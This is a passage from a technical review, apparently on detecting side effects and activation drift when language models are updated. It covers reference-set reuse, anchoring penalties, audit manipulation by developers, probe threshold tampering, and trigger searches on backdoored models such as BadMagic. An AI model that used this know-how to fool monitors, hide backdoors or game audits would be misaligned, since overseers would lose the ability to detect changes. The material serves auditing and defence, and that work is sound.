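At a dose of 75%, the test with reasoning on found no change, with an uncertainty of about 3 points, plus up to another 3 from differences between servers. With reasoning off, the same model gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. Testing thousands more questions with reasoning on would have reduced the 3-point uncertainty but still missed the 30-point drop. A reference set therefore needs separate strata for settings such as reasoning on or off, just as it does for languages.

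The internal reading in the last column is similar to a drift score. It measures how far the average activation at one middle layer has moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, using 115 test prompts with reasoning off. The reading rose steadily with the dose. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone, which did not make the model less aligned, moved it about twice as far as adding the harmful content did. So even when an activation measure correctly detects a change, a team can tell little about harm unless it compares the update with a matched harmless one.

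Adding more prompts would hardly have made the drift reading more precise. Choosing different test prompts changed it by 1% to 3%, whereas repeating the training with another random seed changed some readings by around 20% of the full shift. A team that wants to attribute drift to its training data therefore needs several training runs, but a team that only has to judge one finished model can ignore the variation between seeds.

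The same approach could directly measure what a drift metric misses, although Kaplan did not try this. A team could plant wrong answers about one topic, such as Korean medicine, at several doses, and train a control on the same questions with the baseline's own answers. At each dose, it would compute the drift score with and without Korean medical prompts in the reference set. If both scores rise above the noise floor and the control's score at about the same dose, much of the change is reaching the other prompts through shared computation, and the set can probably omit the Korean medical prompts. If only the score with those prompts does, the team knows roughly how large a change it would miss by leaving them out.

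## Why rotate the reference set and keep it out of training?

The bounds on changed traffic hold only if nobody used the sampled prompts to build or choose the update, because they require every changed input to have had a fair chance of appearing in the sample. If a team trains or selects updates on those prompts, the prompts are no longer typical of the rest of the traffic. A low score may then reflect the training or selection, while other inputs change as much as before.

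### Choosing and tuning

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate updates, each of which changes 5% of answers on real traffic, and tests them all on the same 1,000 prompts. The counts will scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7. If they are independent, the lowest will average about 37. A team that picks that candidate would report 3.7% and an ordinary 95% upper bound of about 4.8%, which is below the true rate. On new prompts, the same candidate would again change about 5%. (Candidates trained on similar data tend to change the same answers, so in practice the bias would be smaller.)

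Dividing the error allowance among the candidates corrects for this if the team fixes the list in advance. Tuning is harder to correct for, because each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. A team might try 100 small adjustments to its training recipe and keep each one that lowers the drift score. Suppose none of them reduces drift on traffic, but each randomly raises or lowers the reference-set score by a typical amount $s$. If the shifts are independent and add up, keeping the favourable ones lowers the score by about $40s$. Fifty adjustments picked without looking at the score would typically shift it by only about $7s$ in either direction.

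Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) for held-out data, the examples that researchers keep out of training to test a finished model. For $k$ tests fixed in advance on $n$ examples, the largest sampling error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. If each test can depend on earlier results, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 examples and 100 tests, these formulas give about 0.07 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

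Their remedy is an algorithm that limits what each test reveals about the held-out data. It compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added. Because the analyst learns little about any one held-out example, they can ask many more questions before the answers become misleading.

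A drift tool could follow the same principle by returning only "pass" or "fail". This conflicts with the earlier advice to look at each prompt's distance, since those distances reveal the most about the set. A team that wants both needs one set of prompts for diagnosis and another for the release decision. Sequential bounds don't solve the problem either, because they don't cover updates built from what a team finds in the sample.

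### When several updates can share a set

An *audit set* consists of prompts that a team keeps out of training and model selection and uses only to judge updates. Usama and Qadir give a condition for using one audit set across a series of updates: no training or promotion decision may have depended on it. (To promote a candidate is to make it the new deployed model.)

The proof assumes that the old and new models were fixed before anyone looked at the audit prompts. Each prompt is then an independent draw that either shows a change or does not, so the usual bound applies. If the team promoted the old model because it did well on these same prompts, the pair of models depends on the sample and the proof no longer applies.

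A team that has already used the set for promotions can still correct for it. Suppose it considers $K$ candidates at each step and may also keep the current model. By step $t$, at most $(K+1)^t$ different pairs of models could have come up for comparison. Usama and Qadir divide the error allowance for that step by this number, starting from

$$\alpha_t=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2t^2},$$

so that the allowances for all steps add up to $\alpha$.

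Reusing one reference set requires fewer prompts than you might expect from the exponent. With four candidates per step, a tolerance of 2% and an update that changes nothing, the fixed-sample bound requires 2,063 prompts at the twentieth step. A fresh set would need only 539 prompts at that step, but twenty fresh sets would need about 9,000 in total.

However, the correction covers only what the team learns from promotions. If an engineer looks at which prompts changed and adjusts the training data to suit them, there are far too many possible models to list, and the team then needs new prompts.

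### Training an update to stay close to the baseline

The most direct way to lower a drift score is to train for it, either by penalising departures from the baseline on the reference prompts or by using null-space projection to protect them. The score on those prompts then mostly measures how well the constraint worked.

Such a penalty can still make the update better, as Usama and Qadir's penalty on multiple-choice prompts did. They call the method *anchoring* and train the model on

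$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal A}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second compares the two models' next-token probabilities at the point where they choose an answer letter, on a set $\mathcal A$ of prompts without labels, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty needs no correct answers, because the baseline's own probabilities are the target. Usama and Qadir took $\mathcal A$ from the 30% of queries they had set aside and measured the results on other queries:

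| LoRA update | Out-of-scope answers changed, plain | With anchoring, β = 1 | Intended effect, plain → anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 → +2.2 points |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 → +6.9 |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 → +84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 → +2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 → +11.7 |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 → +83.9 |

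A stronger penalty, with $\beta = 10$, reduced out-of-scope change from the medical updates to 1.4% on Qwen and 2.5% on Llama. Anchoring therefore cut out-of-scope change for the medical and legal updates by a factor of three to seven. The reduction was larger for the policy update, partly because the penalty kept the model from learning the mistaken rule about answer letters. With shuffled options, the reduction was about fourfold.

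Usama and Qadir had chosen their settings by looking at results on these queries, so the selection problem described above could affect the figures. They had set aside another 11,951 queries and evaluated no model on them during development. They retrained the six anchored updates with two new random seeds and tested them on these held-out queries. All six again kept out-of-scope change within a 5% limit.

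They ran the same kind of test on 13 anchored updates that used full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or smaller or larger Qwen models. Twelve met the limit, changing between 1.6% and 2.9% of out-of-scope answers. The other changed 4.3%, with an upper bound of 5.3%, and had not passed during development either.

Anchoring reduces the intended gain, which matters when that gain is already small. On the full set of 6,277 medical queries, the plain Qwen update gained 2.8 points and the anchored versions gained 1.5 to 2.2. For three of the twelve updates that passed, the medical gain on the new queries was indistinguishable from zero, which makes a low rate of out-of-scope change less impressive.

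The penalty also failed in some settings. On Mistral-7B at the standard learning rate, the anchored medical and policy updates still changed 10.9% and 9.5% of out-of-scope answers. Full fine-tuning at the highest learning rate changed 11.7% to 20.2% despite the penalty.

Those fine-tuning runs also show how far penalised prompts can flatter an update. The rate of change on the set-aside queries, which supplied the penalty, was only about 1 to 3 points lower than on the audit queries. The models had evidently not memorised the penalised prompts. But a 3-point error would be serious for a team with a 2% tolerance, and memorising a reference set of 100 prompts should be much easier than memorising the roughly 10,000 available here. (The comparison with small sets is an inference.)

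The improvement also extended beyond the answer letters that the penalty controlled. When the models wrote out their answers to new multiple-choice questions, anchored updates changed 1.6% to 3.4% of the answers, compared with 9.1% to 35.2% for plain updates. But a penalty on output probabilities lets activations move in ways that do not affect the output, so an anchored update could still have a high drift score.

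In a final experiment, Usama and Qadir applied four updates one after another. Outside all the declared regions, the final model's answers differed from the original's on 4.3% of queries for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% without anchoring. They used the same audit set for all four steps, which the condition allows because they had not used it to train or select any model in the series.

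Anchoring is sound practice as long as the penalty and the judgement use different prompts. Keeping them separate protects against memorisation, but if both sets come from the same pool, neither will include kinds of prompts missing from that pool. Usama and Qadir tested a mild difference between the sets by anchoring on one group of subjects and judging on another. With the stronger penalty, seven of eight runs met the 5% limit, and the eighth reached 5.5%. They kept the prompt format fixed, so the test does not cover the differences in format that mattered most in their other experiments.

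### When the audited party knows the questions

A developer checking its own updates has little reason to cheat, but a regulator or customer may have to rely on a score that the developer wants to be low. Researchers studying audits of online platforms have worked out how much an audit can guarantee when the audited company has a reason to cheat.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that shows an auditor one model and then replaces it with another. The replacement must give the same answers on the audit set $S$, because the auditor could ask those questions again. The audit is *manipulation-proof* if any two models that fit the recorded answers differ by less than $\varepsilon$ on the audited property, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions and runs from −1 to 1.

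Suppose the platform's models can produce any pattern of yes and no answers. The largest possible difference between two models that fit the audit is then

$$2-\big(P(X\in S\mid A=1)+P(X\in S\mid A=0)\big),$$

where $A$ marks the group. If the auditor has queried 10% of each group, this is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. Only the number of queries from each group matters, so no strategy for choosing them can beat random sampling. This is hardly an endorsement of random sampling, since every strategy does badly here.

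Godinot and colleagues also tested four kinds of model, from linear classifiers to boosted decision trees, on three tables of data with between 395 and 22,268 rows. The room for manipulation grew with a model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. On two of the tables, it came close to the maximum. Language models have far more capacity than these classifiers, so one could probably match its baseline on a few thousand known prompts and differ widely elsewhere. (That is an inference from small classifiers.)

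The result depends on the platform choosing its second model after seeing the questions. If a developer fixes the updated model first and the auditor then draws $n$ random prompts, the bound of about $3/n$ holds whatever the model's capacity. A set of 1,000 prompts that gives good evidence about that model can be nearly worthless for testing one built after the draw.

A platform that recognises the auditor's queries can send the auditor one set of answers and its users another, without replacing its model. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, assume the worst case, in which the platform recognises every query. The auditor can still compare the answers with a labelled dataset and become suspicious if the fit is too poor. But if the platform knows the auditor's criterion, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, provided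 such answers exist. The researchers conclude that the auditor must keep the dataset private.

An auditor who has both models' weights can avoid this form of cheating by running the models independently. If the developer runs the models and reports the activations, the developer sees the prompts, and the auditor should not rely on those prompts for the next update.

Secrecy is not the only defence. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), Burnat and Davidson study recommendation systems that can improve a published safety score by replacing a harmful post with an equivalent wording that a classifier rates as less harmful. Their remedy assigns every wording the highest score in its group of equivalents:

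$$\mathrm{Env}(m)(v)=\max_{u\sim v}m(u),$$

where $m$ is the original score and $u\sim v$ means that the two wordings are equivalent. Swapping wordings then gains nothing, even if the platform knows the whole rule. They tested this only on synthetic catalogues, and it protects only against wordings that the auditor has grouped in advance.

A drift check could borrow the idea by running each question in several paraphrases and keeping the largest relative distance. A developer who had trained the model to stay still on one wording would gain little from it. The noise floor would have to use the same maximum. (Nobody in these studies tried this on activations.)

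### Drawing, hiding and committing to prompts

The safest order is to finish the update before the reference prompts exist. A developer can publish a hash of the updated weights, and someone else can then draw prompts from traffic that arrived after training ended. Both sides should also fix the rule for drawing prompts beforehand, including a random seed that neither side controls. Otherwise a team could draw several samples and report the one it liked best.

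Some prompts have to exist earlier, for example because experts need months to write them. If the auditor publishes a hash of the prompt file before training, they can later prove that nobody replaced prompts after seeing the results. The hash doesn't show whether anyone trained on the prompts, so the people who train the model should have no access to the file. The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise a developer who suspected that the auditor was using a public benchmark could hash the benchmark and compare the two hashes. Usama and Qadir's hash covers only the declared region of change, not any prompts.

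Fresh prompts are less useful for tracking a trend. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing every update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh set of shifted inputs. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the arrangement suits drift checks. Engineers can study the persistent set freely and base release decisions on the fresh one. After a decision, the fresh prompts can join the persistent set.

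Comparing results on the persistent and fresh prompts can also reveal overuse of the persistent set. Suppose each set has 1,000 prompts, and an update noticeably changes activations on 20 persistent prompts and 50 fresh ones. The gap of 3 percentage points is about 3.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Either tuning has favoured the persistent prompts, or the fresh ones are more sensitive to updates. To find out which, the team can run an old update, trained before the persistent set came into use, on both sets. If the gap is similar, the fresh prompts are probably more sensitive.

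### Comparing scores from different sets

After a rotation, a score of 1.0% on last year's prompts may not be comparable to a score of 1.5% on this year's. This is a serious problem if only the old score remains, but a team that has kept the old weights can run any earlier pair of models on the new prompts. If last year's update also scores 1.5% on them, this year's update has drifted no further. Re-running five past versions and their original baseline on 1,000 new prompts takes only 6,000 short runs. The team needs to keep the old weights in a usable form and run every version with the same number format and software.

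Rotating the reference set also requires measuring the noise floor again, because noise varies between prompts and CKA depends on the number of prompts. A similar problem affects the activation probes described in the first section. In 18 comparisons using public models, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the unchanged probe and threshold to an updated model.

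In ten of the 18 cases, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC, which measures how well the probes ranked prompts, never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would have missed the problem.

Recomputing the threshold on the updated model returned the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report this, with no need for new labels. Both stored and fresh benign prompts worked. Reusing prompts is therefore not harmful in itself, provided nobody has optimised the update against them or tampered with the collection.

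Tampering can be very effective. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a stored set of 1,000 benign prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored highly. The recomputed threshold rose so far that the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 37% to 71% before the update. An alarm threshold for drift has a similar weakness, because someone who can add unusually noisy prompts to the calibration set can raise the noise floor. (This is an inference, as Shire and Kim studied probes and not drift scores.)

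### Running stored prompts through the updated model

Some monitors can't rotate their prompts so easily. The angle-based probes of Bakker and Louizos, described in the first section, rely on 300 to 600 fixed *anchor prompts* (unrelated to anchoring during training). Each angle is one input to the probe, so replacing an anchor prompt changes what that input means. After an update, the team reruns the same text through the new model, which requires no labels. If it kept the old stored activations, the angles would change even if the update had only rotated all the activations together.

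The results of re-encoding are mixed. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on two Qwen2.5 models and then fine-tuned the models on refusals. Probes that used the angles across all layers held up better than standard probes and also did better than probes that used the angles at a single layer. Moving a probe to a different model was less reliable. A probe for whether a mathematical answer would be correct scored about 52% AUC on GPT-OSS-20B, little better than guessing. A probe trained directly on that model reached about 79%, so the information was present but the transferred probe failed to detect it.

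Shire and Kim also used stored prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the old ones. This preserved the probes' ranking of prompts, consistent with Duan's repairs, which Duan judged successful by AUC, but it often failed to restore the false-alarm rate. The rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map, and in 13 of 27 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. A team that re-encodes or realigns stored prompts should still recompute the threshold and test the result on prompts it did not use for either step.

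## Can inputs be generated that expose what a fixed set misses?

Fresh prompts stop a team from tuning its updates to old ones, but a random sample of the same traffic will still usually miss a change that appears on few inputs. A team that can run both the original and updated models can also look for inputs on which they differ. It can ask a language model to guess the differences and then test the guesses, search for the inputs on which the two models differ most, or use the change in the weights to work out what the updated model has learned to detect.

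Most of the evidence again concerns outputs, and none of the studies below computed a drift score. Their findings are still relevant to drift scores because a team can add any input it finds to the reference set and measure the activations on it.

### Testing a language model's guesses

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a pipeline with five steps:

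1. Group a collection of prompts by meaning and have both models write a full answer to each one.
2. Split the prompts in every group into two parts.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
4. Give a second language model this description and single answers from the second part, without revealing which model wrote them. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 according to which model the description suggests.
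5. Test whether the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance would.

A language model can find some pattern in almost any 20 pairs, so the description must also hold on prompts that weren't used to generate it. Those prompts still come from the original collection. The pipeline doesn't generate new inputs, so it can't reveal a change that affects none of the collected prompts.

Testing many descriptions carries the same risk of false alarms as testing many strata, so Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values (how likely each result would be by chance) from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

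$$p_{(k)}\leq 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted descriptions should then be false.

To run a test with a known answer, the team told a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas. They compared it with the same model without the instruction, using prompts about the other 35 personas. In every run at least one accepted description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups led to it. This test was easy because an instruction to play a role can affect nearly every answer.

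Three real changes to models were harder. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, on three collections: statements about attitudes and personality (Persona), sentence openings mostly about people and groups (BOLD), and TruthfulQA.

| Change to the model | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
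| Ten facts edited in Llama-3-8B | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Harry Potter "unlearned" by Llama-2-7B | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits had surprisingly wide effects. One of them concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model kept steering unrelated prompts towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It described entertainers as political figures. It was also readier to justify harm or deception. A conventional test on the Persona statements, which reads only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, showed almost no shift. A drift score taken only at the last prompt token might have a similar weakness, since much of the difference appeared later in the answers. (This is an inference.)

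The unlearning result depended on the collection. No description passed on the Persona statements, but on BOLD the updated model left blanks, gave vague answers and got more facts wrong. A team using only the Persona statements would have concluded that the update had no side effects.

The pipeline is best suited to changes that affect a sizeable share of a group. The weakest descriptions that passed had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.62. Suppose an update changes a share $s$ of the answers in a group so distinctively that the second language model always recognises them, and leaves the rest alike. Then

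$$\mathrm{AUC}=s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2},$$

so an AUC of 0.57 corresponds to a change in 14% of the answers. A change in 1% would give 0.505. It would probably never get as far as the test anyway, because there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 pairs shown to the first language model would contain it. Smaller groups help if they happen to isolate the affected prompts, and more of them are affordable. Writing and testing a description cost about nine cents, or $18 for all 200.

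### Two Gemini releases and a missed assumption

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi, et al., 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between two models from their answers alone. Both start with the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

One method has a language model list the differences within each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model and applies a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits the reader's activations into many features, few of them active at once. It then looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Neither method needs the activations of the models being compared, so both work on commercial models.

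Kempf and colleagues then tested each proposed difference on 500 other prompts. They define its *frequency* as the share of pairs it applies to, and its *accuracy* as the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model.

They applied both methods to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025, and found several undocumented differences. The stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style, while the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed part of this, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in 5.2% and 11.1% respectively.

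Results were mixed on models with a known change. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found that it promoted harmful actions. This description was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test pairs (3.4%). Only the language-model method reported that the fine-tuned model's answers had also shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. A team that sorted its findings by frequency could easily rank the harmful advice far down the list.

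When a Gemma model was trained to assume that the user is a woman, both methods missed the assumption but found real side effects, such as shorter, less detailed and sometimes unfinished answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated its assumption in these answers, and that few WildChat prompts gave it an opportunity to. A team that did not know about the training could have mistaken the side effects for the whole change.

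The language model and the autoencoder generally performed about equally well, but the language model described behaviour, while the autoencoder tended to pick out tokens. For example, the language model reported that the Gemini preview "uses tables", where the autoencoder picked up more vertical bars and hyphens. The description of behaviour is probably more useful for choosing new prompts.

### Searching for the largest gap

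Software testers have long run two programs on the same input and treated any disagreement as a possible bug. This method, called *differential testing*, doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied it to neural networks by adjusting an input step by step to make several similar networks disagree.

The adjustment uses *gradient ascent*. The program calculates how a small change to each number in the input would affect the disagreement, then changes the input in the direction that increases disagreement fastest. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) explains that the search maximises both disagreement and *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate, at once. *DeepXplore*'s inputs reached 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of random inputs. Users can also restrict the search to realistic alterations of an image, such as different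 lighting.

The same search can look for inputs that an update affects but the reference set misses. The earlier one-layer update $D$ multiplies the third input number by five and adds the result to the output. For an input $k$, the squared movement is $25k_3^2$, and its slope in the third coordinate is $50k_3$. Starting from the input $(1,0,0.01)$, each step with a step size of 0.02 doubles $k_3$, so seven steps raise it from 0.01 to 1.28 and the movement from 0.05 to 6.4. At least in this toy example, a leak that would be lost in rounding noise is enough to guide the search.

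At $(1,0,0)$, however, the slope is exactly zero, so the search never starts. The same happens if the behaviour switches on only beyond a threshold and the starting input lies well below it. Gradient ascent is therefore most useful when the change already has a small effect on the starting prompts, and least useful for a sharp trigger.

Text adds another difficulty, because a search has to swap whole tokens and can't adjust one slightly. One option is to try every token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* does this on the backdoored models described earlier. It adds each token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and ranks the tokens by how much the updated model's probabilities for the first answer token then diverge from the baseline's.

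The sweep ranked BadMagic, the trigger for harmful requests, second out of 72,558 in the fully fine-tuned model. BadMagic ranked 19,424th in the control model, so the sweep had found something specific to the backdoor. The sweep failed to find BadMagic in the LoRA version, where it ranked 1,196th, or the triggers for the other backdoors, none of which ranked better than 3,951st.

This may be partly because the sweep checks only the first answer token, while the whale models begin their answers normally and mention whales after the first sentence. Comparing whole answers would help but take much more compute. An exhaustive search for longer triggers is impractical, since even two-token triggers have more than five billion ordered pairs to test.

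A search for large gaps will also find large noise. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes PrecisionDiff, a tool that looks for safety-relevant disagreements between copies of the same model running at different numerical precisions. Training can't have caused these, because the copies differ only in precision. A team should therefore run the same search on two copies of its baseline, with the same number of attempts and the same variation in numerical conditions, and take the largest gap found there as the noise floor. (This applies the earlier advice about maxima to a search, and no study here tested it.)

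Even a real gap may be unimportant. Kempf and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by how strongly two models disagreed about them, and the top-ranked tokens were mostly formatting. A search based on activation drift might also turn up mostly formatting.

### Letting the weights suggest inputs

A team that holds both sets of weights doesn't have to search blindly. Let $D$ again be the change to one matrix, with strengths $\sigma_i$, input directions $v_i$ and output directions $u_i$. An input $h$ moves the matrix's output by a distance whose square is

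$$\lVert Dh\rVert^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot h)^2 .$$

Inputs move most when they point along the $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$. The team has to run candidate texts and check which ones produce such inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan do something similar with live traffic, though they use the output directions $u_i$. They first run ordinary requests through the updated model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each $u_i$. They then flag any later request whose similarity to a $u_i$ falls outside the recorded range. A language model can summarise the requests at the extremes to suggest what a direction means. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who describe the method, report that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in some models while flagging fewer than 1% of benign ones.

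This monitor can reveal a trigger only after someone sends it. The requests it flags are natural candidates for the reference set because they are real inputs on which the updated model does something unusual along a changed direction.

Petrowitsch and colleagues reverse the method to search for the trigger before it appears in an input. They find the four strongest $v_i$ for each matrix that reads a block's input. They give the updated model a short fixed request followed by one token from the vocabulary, record the activation at that token, and measure how closely it aligns with each direction. They rank all the tokens by their standardised scores, averaged over the first eight layers. Activations in the early layers still mostly reflect the current token, so a token on its own produces an activation much like the one it produced during training.

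The method relies on the earlier point that each training token adds a term to $D$ along its own input. A trigger that decides the answer should therefore contribute strongly. The table gives the best rank of a word from the trigger, with the control alongside:

| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
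| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The ranking is excellent for BadMagic, classical music and Musk, but it does not distinguish the backdoor from harmless training. The control was trained on the same triggers, so it also learned to detect them, although they never changed its answers. For the other two triggers, the words "hate" and "whale" ranked first because the hidden behaviour repeated them so often that they dominated the change in the weights.

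The lists also contain decoys. The Musk list has Trump, Zuckerberg and Buffett among its first ten words, and the classical music list includes the Beatles. These words probably appear because the training data also contained neutral answers about other public figures and normal answers about other kinds of music.

A short list is still useful because the team can test every word on it. The team can add each of the first ten words to ordinary prompts, or write ten questions about each, and compare the two models' full answers. The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* similarly had to confirm every hypothesis by questioning both models. In the sweep, after full fine-tuning, BadMagic had a large effect on the first answer token in the backdoored model but not in its control, which suggests that this test would tell the two apart.

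### Why a trained interpreter could not name the trigger

It would be simpler to ask the updated model what its trigger is. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their own fine-tuning. They made 4,760 small LoRA updates, each teaching a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt opened with a particular three-digit code. They then trained one more LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these updates. Adding this adapter to any of the updated models was meant to make that model name its hidden topic.

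On the 100 updates kept for testing, Qwen3-4B with the adapter usually named the hidden topic, averaging 4.76 on a five-point scale. Without the adapter, the updated model averaged 1.21. A language model that read the updated model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when a different kind of trigger, an invisible space character, hid the topic.

Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test codes right on any of the five models. Guessing would be right once in 1,000 attempts, so an adapter that had learned nothing would probably also get zero out of 500.

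Goel and colleagues suspect that finding a trigger is inherently harder than naming a hidden topic. The model only has to activate some version of the behaviour it has learned to name the topic, but it has to run its own detection circuit backwards to name the trigger. They compare this to a program that returns "yes" only when the hash of its input matches a stored value. Reading the program is enough to see that it might return "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is very hard. They call this explanation partly speculation and suggest combining the adapter with a search.

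A search would have been easy in their own experiment for a team that knew the trigger was a three-digit code, because there are only 1,000 codes to try. An auditor would not know the trigger's format.

A more basic limitation is that the adapters barely transferred from one kind of update to another. One trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on updates that had taught Qwen3-4B a news story, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Both scores are close to those without any adapter. An interpreter of this kind would therefore need training on changes similar to the one it is meant to find.

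### What a found input proves

A single input on which the models differ by more than the noise proves that the update changed something for that input. As with border inputs, it doesn't show how much traffic the change affects. Even if all 20 prompts from a search show a change, the bound on affected traffic still has to come from a separate random sample.

A search that finds nothing gives no bound, because even ten thousand generated prompts are not a sample of traffic. The generator may never write the kind of prompt that matters. A language model asked for varied test questions will probably favour the languages, formats and topics it writes most readily. If it shares training data with the updated model, both may neglect the same kinds of prompt. Its guesses about an update may also be poor, since a language model's judgements of relevance did little better than chance in Usama and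 Qadir's forecasts.

Combining methods with different weaknesses should help. Pope and colleagues propose replacing their fixed prompts with a search that moves towards contexts where the models differ more, but have not tried this. Adding words derived from the weights as starting points would at least make part of the search independent of anyone's idea of a typical prompt.

### From a found input to a new stratum

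A team can get a rate by defining the group the input belongs to and sampling that group at random. Suppose a search finds a Korean question about drug doses that the updated model now answers differently. The team first checks that the difference persists across reruns, then varies the question. It might ask the same thing in English, ask about symptoms instead of doses, and ask in Korean about cooking. If the answers change only for Korean medical questions, the team makes those questions a new stratum.

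Membership in the stratum must depend on the text alone. If the stratum consisted of "questions whose answers changed", its rate of change would be 100% by definition. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) show in *BehaviorBox* how this problem can arise in an automated method. They give a sparse autoencoder a description of each word in its context and the probabilities that two models assign to it. The autoencoder then finds groups of words that one model predicts better than the other. Some groups are very specific, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were".

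Such groups can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), at 9.86 and 9.80. Comparisons between such evenly matched models still found differences, for example in how well they predicted particular kinds of formatting.

But Tjuatja and Neubig use the probabilities to form the groups and then keep only groups with a large gap, so the gap on the original words probably overstates the gap on new ones. Their method also produces a written label for each group, which a team could use as its rule for new text.

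In the Korean example, suppose that 2% of requests match the rule. The team draws 200 of them at random, leaves out the prompts from the search, and finds that 30 show a change. The estimated rate is 15% within the stratum and

$$0.02\times 15\%=0.3\%$$

of all traffic from this group alone. A plain random sample of 1,000 requests would have contained only about 20 Korean medical questions, and about one such sample in 20 would have shown no change in any of them. The team can now report the stratum separately after every update and weight it by its 2% share in the overall figure.

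There may be no traffic to sample for an invented trigger, so the team should keep a few triggered prompts in its persistent set and report their drift separately from any average.
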